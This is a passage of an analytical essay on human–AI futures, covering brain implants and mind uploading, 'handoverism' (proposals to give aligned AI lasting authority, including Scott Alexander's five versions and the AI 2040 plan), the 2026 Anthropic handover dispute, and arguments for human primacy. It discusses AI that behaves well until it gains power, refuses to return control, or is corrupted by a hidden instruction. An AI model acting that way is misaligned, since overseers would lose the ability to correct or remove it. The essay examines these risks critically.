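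Neuralink put its first implant in a person, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. Human Progress, quoting Reuters, reports 12 recipients in September 2025 and 21 by late January 2026. Silverman (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that there were more than 30 by late November, and that the US Food and Drug Administration had just allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study whose results could support an application to sell the device. The implant is still experimental. In December 2025 Musk had promised "high-volume production" for 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*, but about ten more people received the implant between late January and late November, which is not high volume. Grill et al. (2026) put the number of people with comparable implants across the whole field in the tens, up from none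 twenty years earlier.

Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) gives the company's own performance figures. Several Neuralink users have reached 8 to 10 bits a second, the range of an able-bodied person using a mouse, and one, Nick, passed 10 in his first week. Some participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of their ten fingers. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) adds that Nick has fed himself with a robotic arm controlled by his implant. The best result in a 2017 Stanford study of an earlier, wired system was 3.7 bits a second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The improvement is life-changing for someone who cannot move, but it has only brought implants level with a mouse, which healthy people can use without surgery.

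Musk expects later implants to be orders of magnitude faster, and a rival company, Paradromics, already reports a large increase. Its *Think Fast* gives a rate of more than 200 bits a second for the company's device. But that figure measures how much information the hardware can carry, and a person might not be able to think of commands that fast.

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that a brain implant wouldn't let people communicate faster. A very good typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist transmits roughly 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in speech, video games and memory contests, even though the senses take in around a billion bits a second. They concluded that the limit lies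 in the brain, so a telephone would serve Elon Musk as well as an implant.

If they are right, Musk's bandwidth argument fails for anything a person deliberately says to a machine. Supporters of merging could reply that an implant might pick up what people never put into words, and one goal in e184 is to approach "the speed of unconscious cognition". But a machine that acted on impulses its owner had not yet considered would take decisions away from that person, which merging was supposed to prevent.

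Present implants also mainly read from the brain. An implant that made someone more intelligent would have to write to it as well, and nobody knows how to write a skill or an insight into a human brain. Even changing memory or behaviour may need tools that reach below the cortex, which is beyond what current implants can practically do, according to GESDA's *2023 Villars High Level Anticipation Workshop on Neuro-augmentation*. *The Merge*, Vance's magazine profile of Arbaugh, is therefore misleading when it describes AI as "fused right into his brain". The software interprets Arbaugh's attempts to move but does not do his thinking or add to it.

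Altman is backing a different method through Merge Labs, which he co-founded. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reported in January 2026 that the company had raised $252 million from OpenAI and others. Its founders want to combine ultrasound with added proteins that make the activity of neurons easier to detect. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain, compared with a few millimetres for electrodes. The proteins would presumably require a gene therapy, but no existing one spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, one of the founders, said the work would "probably take many years".

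Uploading is much further off. A team would have to preserve a brain, image it finely enough to see every connection between neurons, work out how each neuron behaves, and then simulate the whole brain on a computer. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. The same year, researchers at Harvard and Google imaged about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample.

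More storage will not be enough to upload a human brain. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a roundworm in 1986, but decades later they still could not predict the animal's behaviour from the map, because a wiring diagram leaves out how strongly each connection acts and how it changes. Sam Altman has nevertheless signed up with Nectome, a company that would preserve his brain after death so that somebody could upload it later. Superhuman AI might solve these problems quickly, but then machines would have to surpass people before people could catch up, and people would depend on those machines to help.

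### How a human part slows the whole

Suppose the engineering works. A merged person still has a biological part that thinks at a biological speed, and a rule from computer design shows how much this matters. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that when only part of a job gets faster, the remaining part limits the whole. If a human does a share *h* of the work and AI makes everything else *s* times faster, then

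speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

If a human does 10 per cent of a job and AI does the other 90 per cent a hundred times faster, the whole job gets done about 9 times faster (1 / (0.1 + 0.009)). If AI did the whole job at that speed, it would get done 100 times faster. Faster AI hardly helps while the human still does 10 per cent, because even an infinitely fast machine would make the job only 10 times faster.

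An implant could help by speeding up the human part of the job. Doubling the person's speed would make the whole job run about 17 times faster, and making the person ten times as fast would make it run about 53 times faster. To match the machine working alone, the human part would also have to run a hundred times faster, and it is hard to see what biology would contribute at that speed. A company in a hurry would be tempted to remove the person from the job rather than use an implant.

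The share of the work done by people matters as much as the speed, though. Someone who only sets the goals and approves the result might account for 0.1 per cent of the original work, and the job would still run about 91 times faster. Amdahl's law is therefore a strong argument against merged people as workers, but a much weaker one against people, merged or not, who keep the final say. The law also covers only speed, and a slow human contribution would be worth having if it improved the result enough.

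The evidence that people and AI do better together than either does alone is mixed. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average the teams did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together usually improved the result when the human was the more capable of the two, and worsened it when the AI was. The losses came mainly in decisions, and the teams did better at creating things such as text.

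Later experiments with chatbots found something similar. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those who couldn't scored 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues tested nearly 1,300 members of the public. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of the written medical scenarios, but people using them did so in less than 35 per cent, no better than people without them.

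The strongest contrary result comes from *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Nikolas Zöller and colleagues, 2025), which pooled diagnoses by doctors and several AI models on more than 2,000 cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AIs. Doctors and machines made different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's. Combining them can help even when the AI is somewhat better than the human, but it helps less as the AI makes fewer mistakes that a human can correct. All three studies used models from 2024 or earlier, which are far weaker than those of late 2026.

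A supporter of merging could object that the people in these teams were typing at a separate machine. Many of Bean's participants left out important symptoms or failed to act on a correct suggestion, and a direct link to the brain might prevent both. It would help less with the problem Vaccaro and colleagues found, which is largely that people don't know when to trust the machine over themselves. With a direct link they would get more advice, but they would still have to judge whether to take it. If the machine decides that too, the merged person's decisions are really the machine's.

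### What competition might strip away

Even if merged minds kept up with AI, competition might remove whatever made them worth preserving. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes this danger in a scenario where uploaded minds compete freely. Software can copy itself quickly, so the kind of mind that earned the most would soon make up most of the population, whether or not anyone would want to be that kind of mind.

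Bostrom sketched two bad outcomes. In one, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules that do each task better and more cheaply. Each replacement makes commercial sense, but the result may be an advanced economy with no conscious beings left in it. In the other, minds remain conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, art, dancing and idle conversation may have helped our ancestors partly by showing off their health and intelligence. Minds that could demonstrate their abilities more efficiently would gain nothing from these activities, and those that gave them up would outcompete the rest.

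Under Amdahl's law, the slow parts of a merged mind would limit its overall speed, so a competitor would want to remove them, but they may be the parts that made it someone. Bostrom offered these outcomes as possibilities, not as likely. They require competition so fierce that a mind has no resources to spare for hobbies, whereas rich people today can afford many. His remedy was a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the top of the world order, which could be a democratic world government and could limit such competition. But a world able to control competition among uploads could probably also have controlled the race to build superintelligence, and then people would not have needed to merge to survive it.

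### Whether merging would also end humanity

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former transhumanist, thinks people can't escape replacement by merging with machines. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) first argues that an uploaded copy of you would not be you. Software can be copied, so a technician could make two uploads of the same mind and send one to France and the other to China. If both were you, you would be in two places at once, and if one were deleted, you would be both alive and dead. Torres concludes that selves can't be duplicated and therefore can't be uploaded. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, whom Torres quotes, calls uploading "a very technologically sophisticated" form of suicide.

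The argument shows that two uploads cannot both be the same individual as the original, since they are not the same individual as each other, but it leaves open whether a single upload could be. Someone might hold that you survive as long as there is only one continuation of your memories, character and plans. Strangely, your survival could then depend on whether somebody made a second copy in another room. Derek Parfit accepted this consequence in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and concluded that identity is not what matters. On his view, people should care about whether their mental life continues, and it can continue in two people at once.

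Another transhumanist reply, which Moravec helped develop, is to replace the brain's neurons one at a time, so that there is no moment when the original stops and a copy starts. This makes survival seem more plausible, but a gradual process can still end in a loss, and philosophers have not settled whether the person would survive. The investor Peter Thiel, himself a transhumanist, told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he would rather keep his body than have "a computer program that simulates me". The dispute matters much less for implants, because the recipient's own brain remains alive.

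Torres also objects that ordinary humans would die out whether their successors were separate machines or transformed people. Torres distinguishes a "coexistence view", in which posthumans and ordinary humans live side by side, from a "replacement view", in which posthumans take over entirely. Torres considers coexistence "totally implausible".

Torres places supporters of both routes within TESCREAL, an acronym that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced in 2023 for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres and Gebru regard these as one overlapping bundle of ideas descended from twentieth-century eugenics. The movements do have real connections, since many of the same people appear in several of them, but the label also groups people who want to become software with people whose main interest is giving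 money to fight malaria. The writer Ozy Brennan objects that it treats very different philosophies as a monolithic movement. Belonging to one of these movements is not evidence that a person wants humanity to die out.

In *The penalty of Adams*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) rejects the critic Adam Kirsch's pairing of transhumanists with antihumanists, who think the world would be better without people. Most living transhumanists, he writes, do not see human extinction as necessary, unavoidable or desirable. He adds that evolution does not work by replacing old forms with new ones. Bacteria flourished after more complex cells appeared, and birds and lizards did well after mammals spread. Even if people did eventually change beyond recognition, he argues, a world without the human form could still have human values.

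His examples prove that a new form does not have to wipe out an older one, but not that coexistence is likely. Bacteria survived partly because they live in places and on foods that complex cells don't monopolise, whereas posthumans and humans might want the same land and energy. A closer comparison is with Neanderthals and other human species, which once shared the planet with *Homo sapiens* and are now extinct. But Torres also goes too far in treating the outcome as obvious. The first posthumans would have unenhanced parents and friends, and people often protect those who are of no economic use to them. No one knows whether that affection would last for centuries, and coexistence could also take the form of McCoy's zoo.

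Transhumanists emphasize choice above all. If everyone who changed did so freely and everyone else could stay as they were, humanity might end without anyone being wronged, much as a language can die out because its speakers prefer another. For this to happen, people would have to be able to afford enhancement and to refuse it safely. Erler and Müller think civilians are unlikely to be forced to accept brain surgery in the near future, but they worry about soldiers, who must obey orders, and about employees whose bosses want them to wear brain monitors.

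The usual argument for merging with machines is that people who don't will lose their jobs and influence. This makes free choice even harder, because the more convincing the argument is, the more people stand to lose by refusing. The Nation quotes Kurzweil as saying that anyone who declines to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate".

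## The view that aligned AI should be given control

Handoverists think an aligned AI could govern better than people do, and that humans should therefore deliberately give it lasting authority over society. Unlike people who hope to merge with machines to keep up with them, handoverists doubt that anyone needs to keep up. Humans would give up their political role but keep their lives, their property and their claim to have the world run for their benefit.

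Scott Alexander, an essayist with a large following in Silicon Valley, made the main case for this view in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Critics of successionism had begun to count people like him as successionists, and he wanted to distinguish handover from successionism, which he calls "a compact description of the thing that AI safety is against". Handoverists put human interests first and think that giving aligned AIs control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds handover plausible, but admits that any discussion of it will sound like science fiction.

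Suppose an AI in charge decided it could create more happiness by giving humanity's share of the world's resources to other minds. A successionist might approve, but a handoverist would think the AI had betrayed its purpose.

Some proposals fall between handover and replacement. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, wants AIs that work out what is morally best and pursue it, even if it differs greatly from what people value now. The blogger also expects almost all future sentient beings to be digital, so most of the benefits would go to machines. The proposal is still close to handover because the blogger suggests a bargain in which humans would control the solar system and AIs would control the rest of the universe.

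### Government as a service

Alexander thinks handing control to AI sounds wrong to people mainly because they have a nationalist picture of the state, in which it expresses the life of a people and its leader should be one of them. He prefers a liberal picture, in which the state provides services such as coordination, public order and redistribution. He argues that if robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people do, cities would eventually let them. He sees no reason to treat legislators differently, or a president, whom everyone already calls a public servant.

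The comparison with rubbish collection works well for routine government services such as issuing driving licences, which few people would mind leaving to a machine. It works less well for redistribution, because everyone agrees that the bins should be emptied but people disagree about how much the state should redistribute and from whom. Somebody has to decide what the goal is before an AI can do that job well. A city can also dismiss a rubbish company, partly because the company doesn't command the police. An AI that ran the government might command them, which would make it harder to remove.

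People can care about the difference between being served well and governing themselves without being nationalists. If a woman's relatives took over her finances against her will, she would have grounds to complain even if they doubled her money, and her complaint would have nothing to do with their ethnicity.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that democracies already let representatives decide most things, stop children from voting and develop cancer treatments without asking the public to vote on them. Perhaps democratic participation is valuable only because it leads to good decisions. These examples show that people will let others decide for them, but each has a way out that an AI with permanent authority would not offer. Voters can remove a representative, children grow up, and patients can refuse a treatment.

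The blogger also replies that many people might accept losing their vote if an AI's decisions were good enough to prevent wars and end poverty. This reply is harder to dismiss than the first, because anyone who disagrees has to say how much suffering they would tolerate to keep self-government, and few critics of giving AI control have tried to.

### Five versions, from weakest to strongest

Alexander describes five possible arrangements. In the weakest, "Kemalist AI", elected humans still make the laws and command the armed forces, but AIs have replaced the soldiers. These AIs are loyal to democracy rather than to any person or group. Officials can overrule them on everything except an attempt to end democracy, in which case the AIs can overrule the officials.

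The name refers to Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. Turkey's army long saw itself as the guardian of his principles, and it forced out elected governments four times between 1960 and 1997. This makes the precedent awkward, because it shows that a guardian that decides for itself when democracy is in danger can also threaten democracy.

In "President Claude", Alexander imagines a perfectly aligned future version of Claude, Anthropic's AI, running for US president in 2028 against JD Vance, Marco Rubio, Gavin Newsom and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Its candidacy would require a constitutional amendment. This Claude is wiser and kinder than its rivals and cannot lie, and Alexander asks whether readers would vote for it. If the rest of the constitution stayed the same, Claude could veto laws, but Congress could override the veto or remove Claude by impeachment, and voters could choose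 someone else four years later.

Alexander points out that white people who voted for Barack Obama weren't looking for a president who resembled them, and he thinks voters should take the same attitude toward an AI candidate. But he assumes the candidate's virtues in his example, whereas real voters would have to judge them from a campaign. Alexander himself worries that "AI-optimized superpropaganda" will decide future elections.

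In the "Parliament of Angels", everyone has an AI representative. A citizen might train it by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire, or naming a favourite pundit and a few points on which they disagree. The AIs then negotiate for thousands of hours, and each votes as its citizen would if that person were smarter and better informed. Citizens can overrule their own AIs by voting directly, though other people's AIs may still outvote them.

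Alexander wants to avoid relying on either corrupt politicians or overworked voters. He gives the example of a Californian ballot measure that promises to end homelessness but spends one cent on it and gives $10 billion to a special interest. Citizens can overrule the AI, but someone too busy to read the bill may also be too busy to check how the AI voted.

The fourth version, according to Michael Parekh (2026) in *AI*, is the "Night Watchman". Philosophers use the term "night-watchman state" for a government that protects people from violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little else. A night-watchman AI would stop anyone who attacked or robbed someone else and otherwise leave people alone. Nobody could overrule it on what counts as an attack, a category that might cover a great deal once a small laboratory can make a terrible weapon.

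In the last version, which Alexander calls "God", the AI would have final authority over everyone. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes him as saying that once people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". She takes this to be the version he favours.

Alexander would let this AI choose a direction "for itself and for humanity", which stretches his own definition of handover by adding the AI's interests to those of humans. He could reply that a fully aligned AI's interests would match what was good for people anyway. But then the outcome would depend on whether the people who checked its alignment were right.

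AI decides more in each successive version, but the versions don't become steadily harder to reverse. A Kemalist army looks like the mildest version, yet it is one of the hardest to undo. Voters could remove President Claude after one term, but they could not vote out the army, because if politicians could retrain it whenever they won an election, a would-be dictator could do so too.

### A guardian against coups

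Alexander thinks the alternative to an AI guardian may be much worse. In a democracy today, officials who want to become tyrants need workers to keep the economy running and soldiers to enforce their orders, and both can refuse. *Liberty by Design* also argues that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even if ordered to, and adds that employees can warn the public about abuses. If machines did all this work, a handful of officials could seize power without anyone else's help. Alexander fears that they might also keep it forever, since very advanced technology could let them control other people's minds.

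He doesn't think the usual safeguards would work:

- If the president commands the AI army, the president can carry out a coup.
- If the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve every order, they can carry one out together and divide the spoils.
- If every citizen owns an equally good AI, the economy may be fair, but the army still has to take orders from someone.
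- If 51 per cent of voters must approve each order with a personal cryptographic key, a small group can't take over, but Alexander doubts that any country would adopt such a system.

The remaining option is an army that refuses to join a coup because of its own values, as human soldiers sometimes do. Alexander considers this a form of handing over control, but he thinks it differs from today's reliance on soldiers only in being "more final".

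Much of his argument depends on time, because the defenders of freedom have to win every time and a dictator only once. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the chance of a successful coup is 1 per cent a year. The chance of at least one coup in a century is then

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Suppose a guardian AI would remove the risk of a coup completely, but has a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned from the start. Installing it would be safer than going without one over any period longer than about 22 years, and much safer over a century. Waiting could be safer still. A ten-year delay would add a coup risk of about 10 per cent, but if research in those years cut the chance of misalignment from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, the total risk would fall to about 14 per cent. This assumes that a coup and a misaligned guardian would be equally bad, and that a guardian that starts out aligned stays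 aligned.

A general who plans a coup with human soldiers has to win over many people, each with a separate conscience. An AI army, however, might consist of copies of one model, so a single flaw or hidden instruction could corrupt all of it at once. Whoever trained the army would then be in the best position to carry out the coup it was meant to prevent. Some researchers now study this danger in its own right.

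Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only Kemalist AI. An army that refuses to overthrow democracy has a veto, but it doesn't need the power to write laws, so someone could accept an AI guardian and still want people to make them. Alexander's case for President Claude relies on a different argument, that human politicians are so bad that better rulers would save many lives.

### The handover in "AI 2040"

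In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a plan that also ends in handover, but much later. It describes in detail what the group thinks governments should do. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress in their announcement that the plan is a recommendation and not a prediction. Alexander is not a listed author, but he explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that he wrote some of the text.

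The plan starts with the United States and China agreeing in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Companies make all their AI research public, so that dozens of them can catch up with the leaders and governments can see what everyone is doing. The Japanese technology site ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* summarises the later stages. From 2030 to 2035, AI advances no further than the level of top human experts. Even so, by 2035 machines do about 85 per cent of the work, and each American receives a dividend of around $1 million a year. AI then stays under the same limit for several more years while researchers learn how to train honest, altruistic AIs and how to check that they have succeeded.

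Superintelligence arrives only in 2040. If the checks confirm that it is safe, people then transfer control of infrastructure and the armed forces to AI. AIs also inspect each new generation of AIs.

*AI 2040* warns, as Alexander does, of a few people with an obedient AI army. Its authors put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 to 30 per cent, according to ITmedia, but they don't think alignment alone would solve the problem. If one company aligned its AI during a race, a tiny group or even one person would command the world's only superintelligences for some months. In *AI 2040*, many companies in several countries advance together, so no one has that power when the handover comes.

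This proposal is more cautious than asking a godlike AI to arrange the world, but it is harder to carry out because rival governments must enforce a limit on a very profitable technology for a decade. Introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox say that decade would be spent solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and "keeping the whole thing reversible". Handing over the armed forces would be much harder to reverse, and the plan delays that decision without avoiding it.

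### Trust, reversal and consent

Teslo asks how anyone could determine that an AI was benevolent. An AI that wanted power for bad ends would have a strong reason to behave well until it had that power, so good behaviour beforehand is weak evidence of benevolence.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that handing the world to a misaligned AI would be extremely bad, and lists conditions that AIs should meet first. They should have stable preferences, be better at philosophy than the best humans and remain willing to change their values for good reasons. People should also have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. This evidence could come from seeing them behave well in important situations where they could have misbehaved, or from interpretability research, which tries to read an AI's motives from its internal workings. The AIs should then prove themselves on smaller jobs, such as running a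 company, and advise on high-stakes decisions before making them.

Reading an AI's motives directly would help most, if researchers could do it reliably, because the result wouldn't depend on how the AI chose to behave. A trial in which the AI runs a company would be less informative, because the board could dismiss it for doing badly, which would give it a reason to please the board whatever its motives. The trial wouldn't show how the AI would behave if it ran the world and nobody could dismiss it.

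Bentham's Bulldog also argues that doubts about alignment are no objection in principle to giving AI control, since in 500 years people will surely either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. That may be true, but it is a better argument for waiting than for handing over control soon.

If people handed control to an AI and regretted it, an aligned AI would presumably return it when asked. But people would most need control back if the AI turned out to be misaligned, and then it might refuse, even if it had promised to step down. A safeguard that doesn't depend on the AI's goodwill, such as human control of the power supply or the weapons, would work better, but people who kept such a safeguard wouldn't really have handed over control.

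Supporters can reply that refusing to hand over control has permanent consequences too. Alexander's dictator would also be impossible to remove, and Bentham's Bulldog worries that people will spread today's moral mistakes across the galaxy. These risks are serious, but people who keep control for now can usually still hand it over later, unless a coup or a catastrophe comes first. If they hand it over now, they may never get it back. Supporters therefore need to show that handover is urgent as well as desirable.

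The question of consent would remain even if an AI were certain to be benevolent. Teslo doesn't see how most of humanity would get to agree to being governed by one. The version in which AI rules as a God requires no vote. President Claude could be elected, but only by Americans, and its command of the American armed forces would affect people elsewhere too.

Some supporters of AI rule appeal to what people would agree to. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. In the podcast episode *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, the activist Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, objects that Yudkowsky never properly considered humanity's consent. The host, Liron Shapira, thinks the proposal already includes enough consent.

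The argument for giving aligned AI control relies on a prediction that people would consent, which isn't the same as their actual consent. A surgeon who correctly predicts that a conscious patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. Surgeons do operate without asking when a patient is unconscious and will otherwise die, so the argument would be stronger if humanity were about to be destroyed and had no time to vote. But a plan such as *AI 2040*, which takes more than ten years, leaves plenty of time to ask.

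### The dispute of November 2026

It is hard to say how many people in AI hold this view. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the leading companies holds some version of it, as does a higher share of people in core roles at those companies. The estimate is Teslo's impression from conversations with people in and around the companies, who may not be typical, and she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing her essay.

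The estimate also mixes people who welcome AI rule with people who are resigned to it. An employee of one big AI company told Teslo that it was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. Counting him as a supporter would mistake a forecast for an endorsement. The same caution applies to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, who, according to Parekh, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff".

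On 25 November, Madison Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions described a consensus "among some employees", which could mean a large group or a small one, that humans will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. Mills also mentioned an old company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often called for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

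The story also contrasted Anthropic with its rivals. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang had both spoken against ceding control, and OpenAI's Dean Ball calls the expectation of handover a "silent consensus". Anthropic's competitors have a commercial reason to make it look hostile to human freedom. The story may still be true, but that motive is a reason to want named sources.

Amodei replied on X the same day, and NDTV Profit printed his full statement. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that autocrats have claimed for millennia to make faster and better decisions than democracies. He doubted the claim, but thought nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination even if it were true, and he applied the same argument "word for word" to government by AI.

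This directly rejects the idea of the state as a service provider. It counts most clearly against the God version. President Claude is a harder case, because voters would have legitimately elected it and could remove it. Amodei would presumably still object, since he wants humans to keep making political decisions.

He also accused Axios of confusing government by AI with AI that does particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks automating such tasks will save many lives, but he might slow or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs. He wants limits on AI that builds its own successors without meaningful human supervision.

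The distinction explains some of the remarks that Axios quoted against Amodei. When he said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, he could have been talking about cars and hospitals. The distinction works less well for weapons. He has also said that democracies may one day need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies deploy them first, although he points out that Anthropic risked its future by refusing to let its existing models be used in them. Aiming a weapon is a task, but an army of such weapons would also need a rule about whose orders to obey, which is the problem Alexander's Kemalist AI starts from.

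Using AI to build AI is another difficult case. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that Amodei did not say where he would draw the line on AI that improves itself. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market debut that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September. This automates a task, but it also gives Claude a large part in making its next version.

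Axios's follow-up, reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), repeated that people familiar with Anthropic's discussions say it is common there to believe that AI will take over decisions humans now make. This doesn't contradict Amodei, who was describing his own opinion. His employees could disagree with him, and they could also expect AI to take over these decisions without wanting it to. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz found Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. He also reported that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has disavowed the "silent consensus".

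Mowshowitz thinks that unless people decide not to build superintelligence at all, every alternative to handover he has seen would either lead to something worse or soon fall apart. He thinks most AI companies know that the public doesn't want a handover, have no better plan, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that wiser AIs will help them find one. If he is right, an executive who rejects handover while trying to build superintelligence still has to explain how people would stay in control of it.

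## The view that humans must stay in charge

The usual reason for keeping people in charge of AI is that somebody has to catch its mistakes. That reason weakens as the machines improve, and it would disappear if they became wiser than people. Defenders of human primacy want people to stay in charge permanently, so they need a reason that doesn't depend on humans being better at the job.

### Inheritance and standing

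Dean Ball of OpenAI looked for such a reason in *The Silent Consensus* (November 2026), an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, adapted from a lecture at Harvard. Ball thinks many people in the AI industry believe, but seldom say aloud, that humans will inevitably lose their primacy, or at least that nobody can describe a future with superintelligence in which they keep it. People can believe this and hate it, and Ball himself detests the sense of inevitability. He writes that he could not look his baby son in the eyes if he gave in to it.

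Ball thinks that humans collectively have no serious rival for the world's resources, but he doesn't think anyone controls the world even now, since no single "we" makes its decisions. He also refuses to rely on the idea that AI lacks "genuine understanding", because machines have begun to make progress on problems that people had failed to solve for centuries.

Instead, he argues that civilisation belongs to humans by inheritance. People rose from primitive beginnings, discovered morality and law, and built the civilisation that now exists, which each generation looks after as a steward. This argument would still hold if machines became wiser than people, because they could not change the fact that humans built it.

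But an owner is free to hire a better manager or give the estate away, whereas a steward has to do what is best for it. If a machine would look after civilisation better than people, a conscientious steward might have to let it. Ball's idea of stewardship includes taking part in what the philosopher Michael Oakeshott called "the conversation of mankind", which nobody can do by proxy. That is a good reason for people to keep taking part, but it doesn't entitle them to the final say. Ball also concedes that machines that have read nearly everything people ever wrote are, in some sense, heirs too.

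His argument about standing is stronger. A citizen with poor judgement has the same vote as a wise neighbour, and Ball sees no reason why a wise machine should change that. People's lives can go well or badly, and they suffer the consequences of their own mistakes, which gives them a claim to make the decisions. Democracies have already had to choose between this principle and rule by the clever. Britain gave many university graduates a second vote until Parliament abolished it in 1948, and few people now want it back.

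Equal standing doesn't guarantee human primacy, though. If machines also became citizens, a company could make a billion copies of one, and the copies could outvote everyone else even if every human kept their vote. So Ball also needs to claim either that machines lack equal standing or that each copy doesn't get its own share of power.

### Dignity and responsibility

*Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence by two Vatican departments, teaches that a person's worth comes from being made in the image of God, not from skills or achievements. Anyone who accepts this can encounter a wiser machine without feeling less valuable. Many people who don't share the theology also believe that all humans have equal dignity.

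But dignity alone doesn't require self-government. The Church teaches that everyone has equal dignity, yet it is not a democracy, and for centuries popes were content for kings to rule most Catholics. An AI that ruled kindly might respect its subjects' dignity better than many kings did.

A more specific argument is that humans must stay in charge because only they can be held responsible. According to *Antiqua et nova*, only the human being is truly a moral agent, someone who chooses freely and accepts the consequences, so people must answer for what they do with AI. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. The secular version of the argument is that a machine has no career or freedom to lose, whereas people wronged by an official can demand an explanation, sue, or vote the government out.

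The argument from responsibility holds only if machines can never take responsibility, however wise they become. The Vatican's view of the person rules out machines taking responsibility, but a secular defender of human primacy can't be so sure. The argument also requires humans to make the decisions, not just approve them. A minister who approves a plan that only a machine understands will get the blame if it goes wrong, but has hardly made the decision.

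### Consent

Garrison Lovely, a journalist with a forthcoming book called *Obsolete*, objects on democratic grounds to the attempt to build machines that can replace all human labour. In his newsletter, also called *Obsolete*, he focused on this attempt more than on the idea of AI rule, which Dario Amodei had just disowned. "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance," he wrote on the day of the Axios story about Anthropic. He thinks a legitimate process for so large a change would start by asking whether to build the technology at all.

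AI companies consult the public, but on narrower matters. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked around 1,000 Americans to help update Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the AI should behave. Lovely calls this dressed-up market research, because the company decides what to do with the answers and never asks whether Claude should exist. He also warns that joint oversight by elected governments could come too late. Amodei told CBS in September that it would be "the work of years", but he has written that AI equal to a "country of geniuses" could arrive as soon as next year.

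Lovely answers the objection that nobody voted for the printing press by asking readers to imagine an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapon and was merely open to letting governments have a say in its use. Most inventions leave people free to ignore them or give societies time to adapt. If AI will do what its makers predict, it is more like nuclear weapons than like those inventions, and its makers can't consistently describe it as the most important event in history and regulate it like a new phone.

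Consent would still matter if machines were much wiser than people, because being right about what is good for someone doesn't give you their permission. But people can consent to AI rule. If a well-informed public freely elected an AI president, a democrat would have no objection to how it took office. Lovely partly accepts the case for handing over decisions that machines make better. If robot surgeons were clearly superior, he writes, it might become unethical to let humans operate. He objects to a tiny group of technologists making such choices permanently for everyone.

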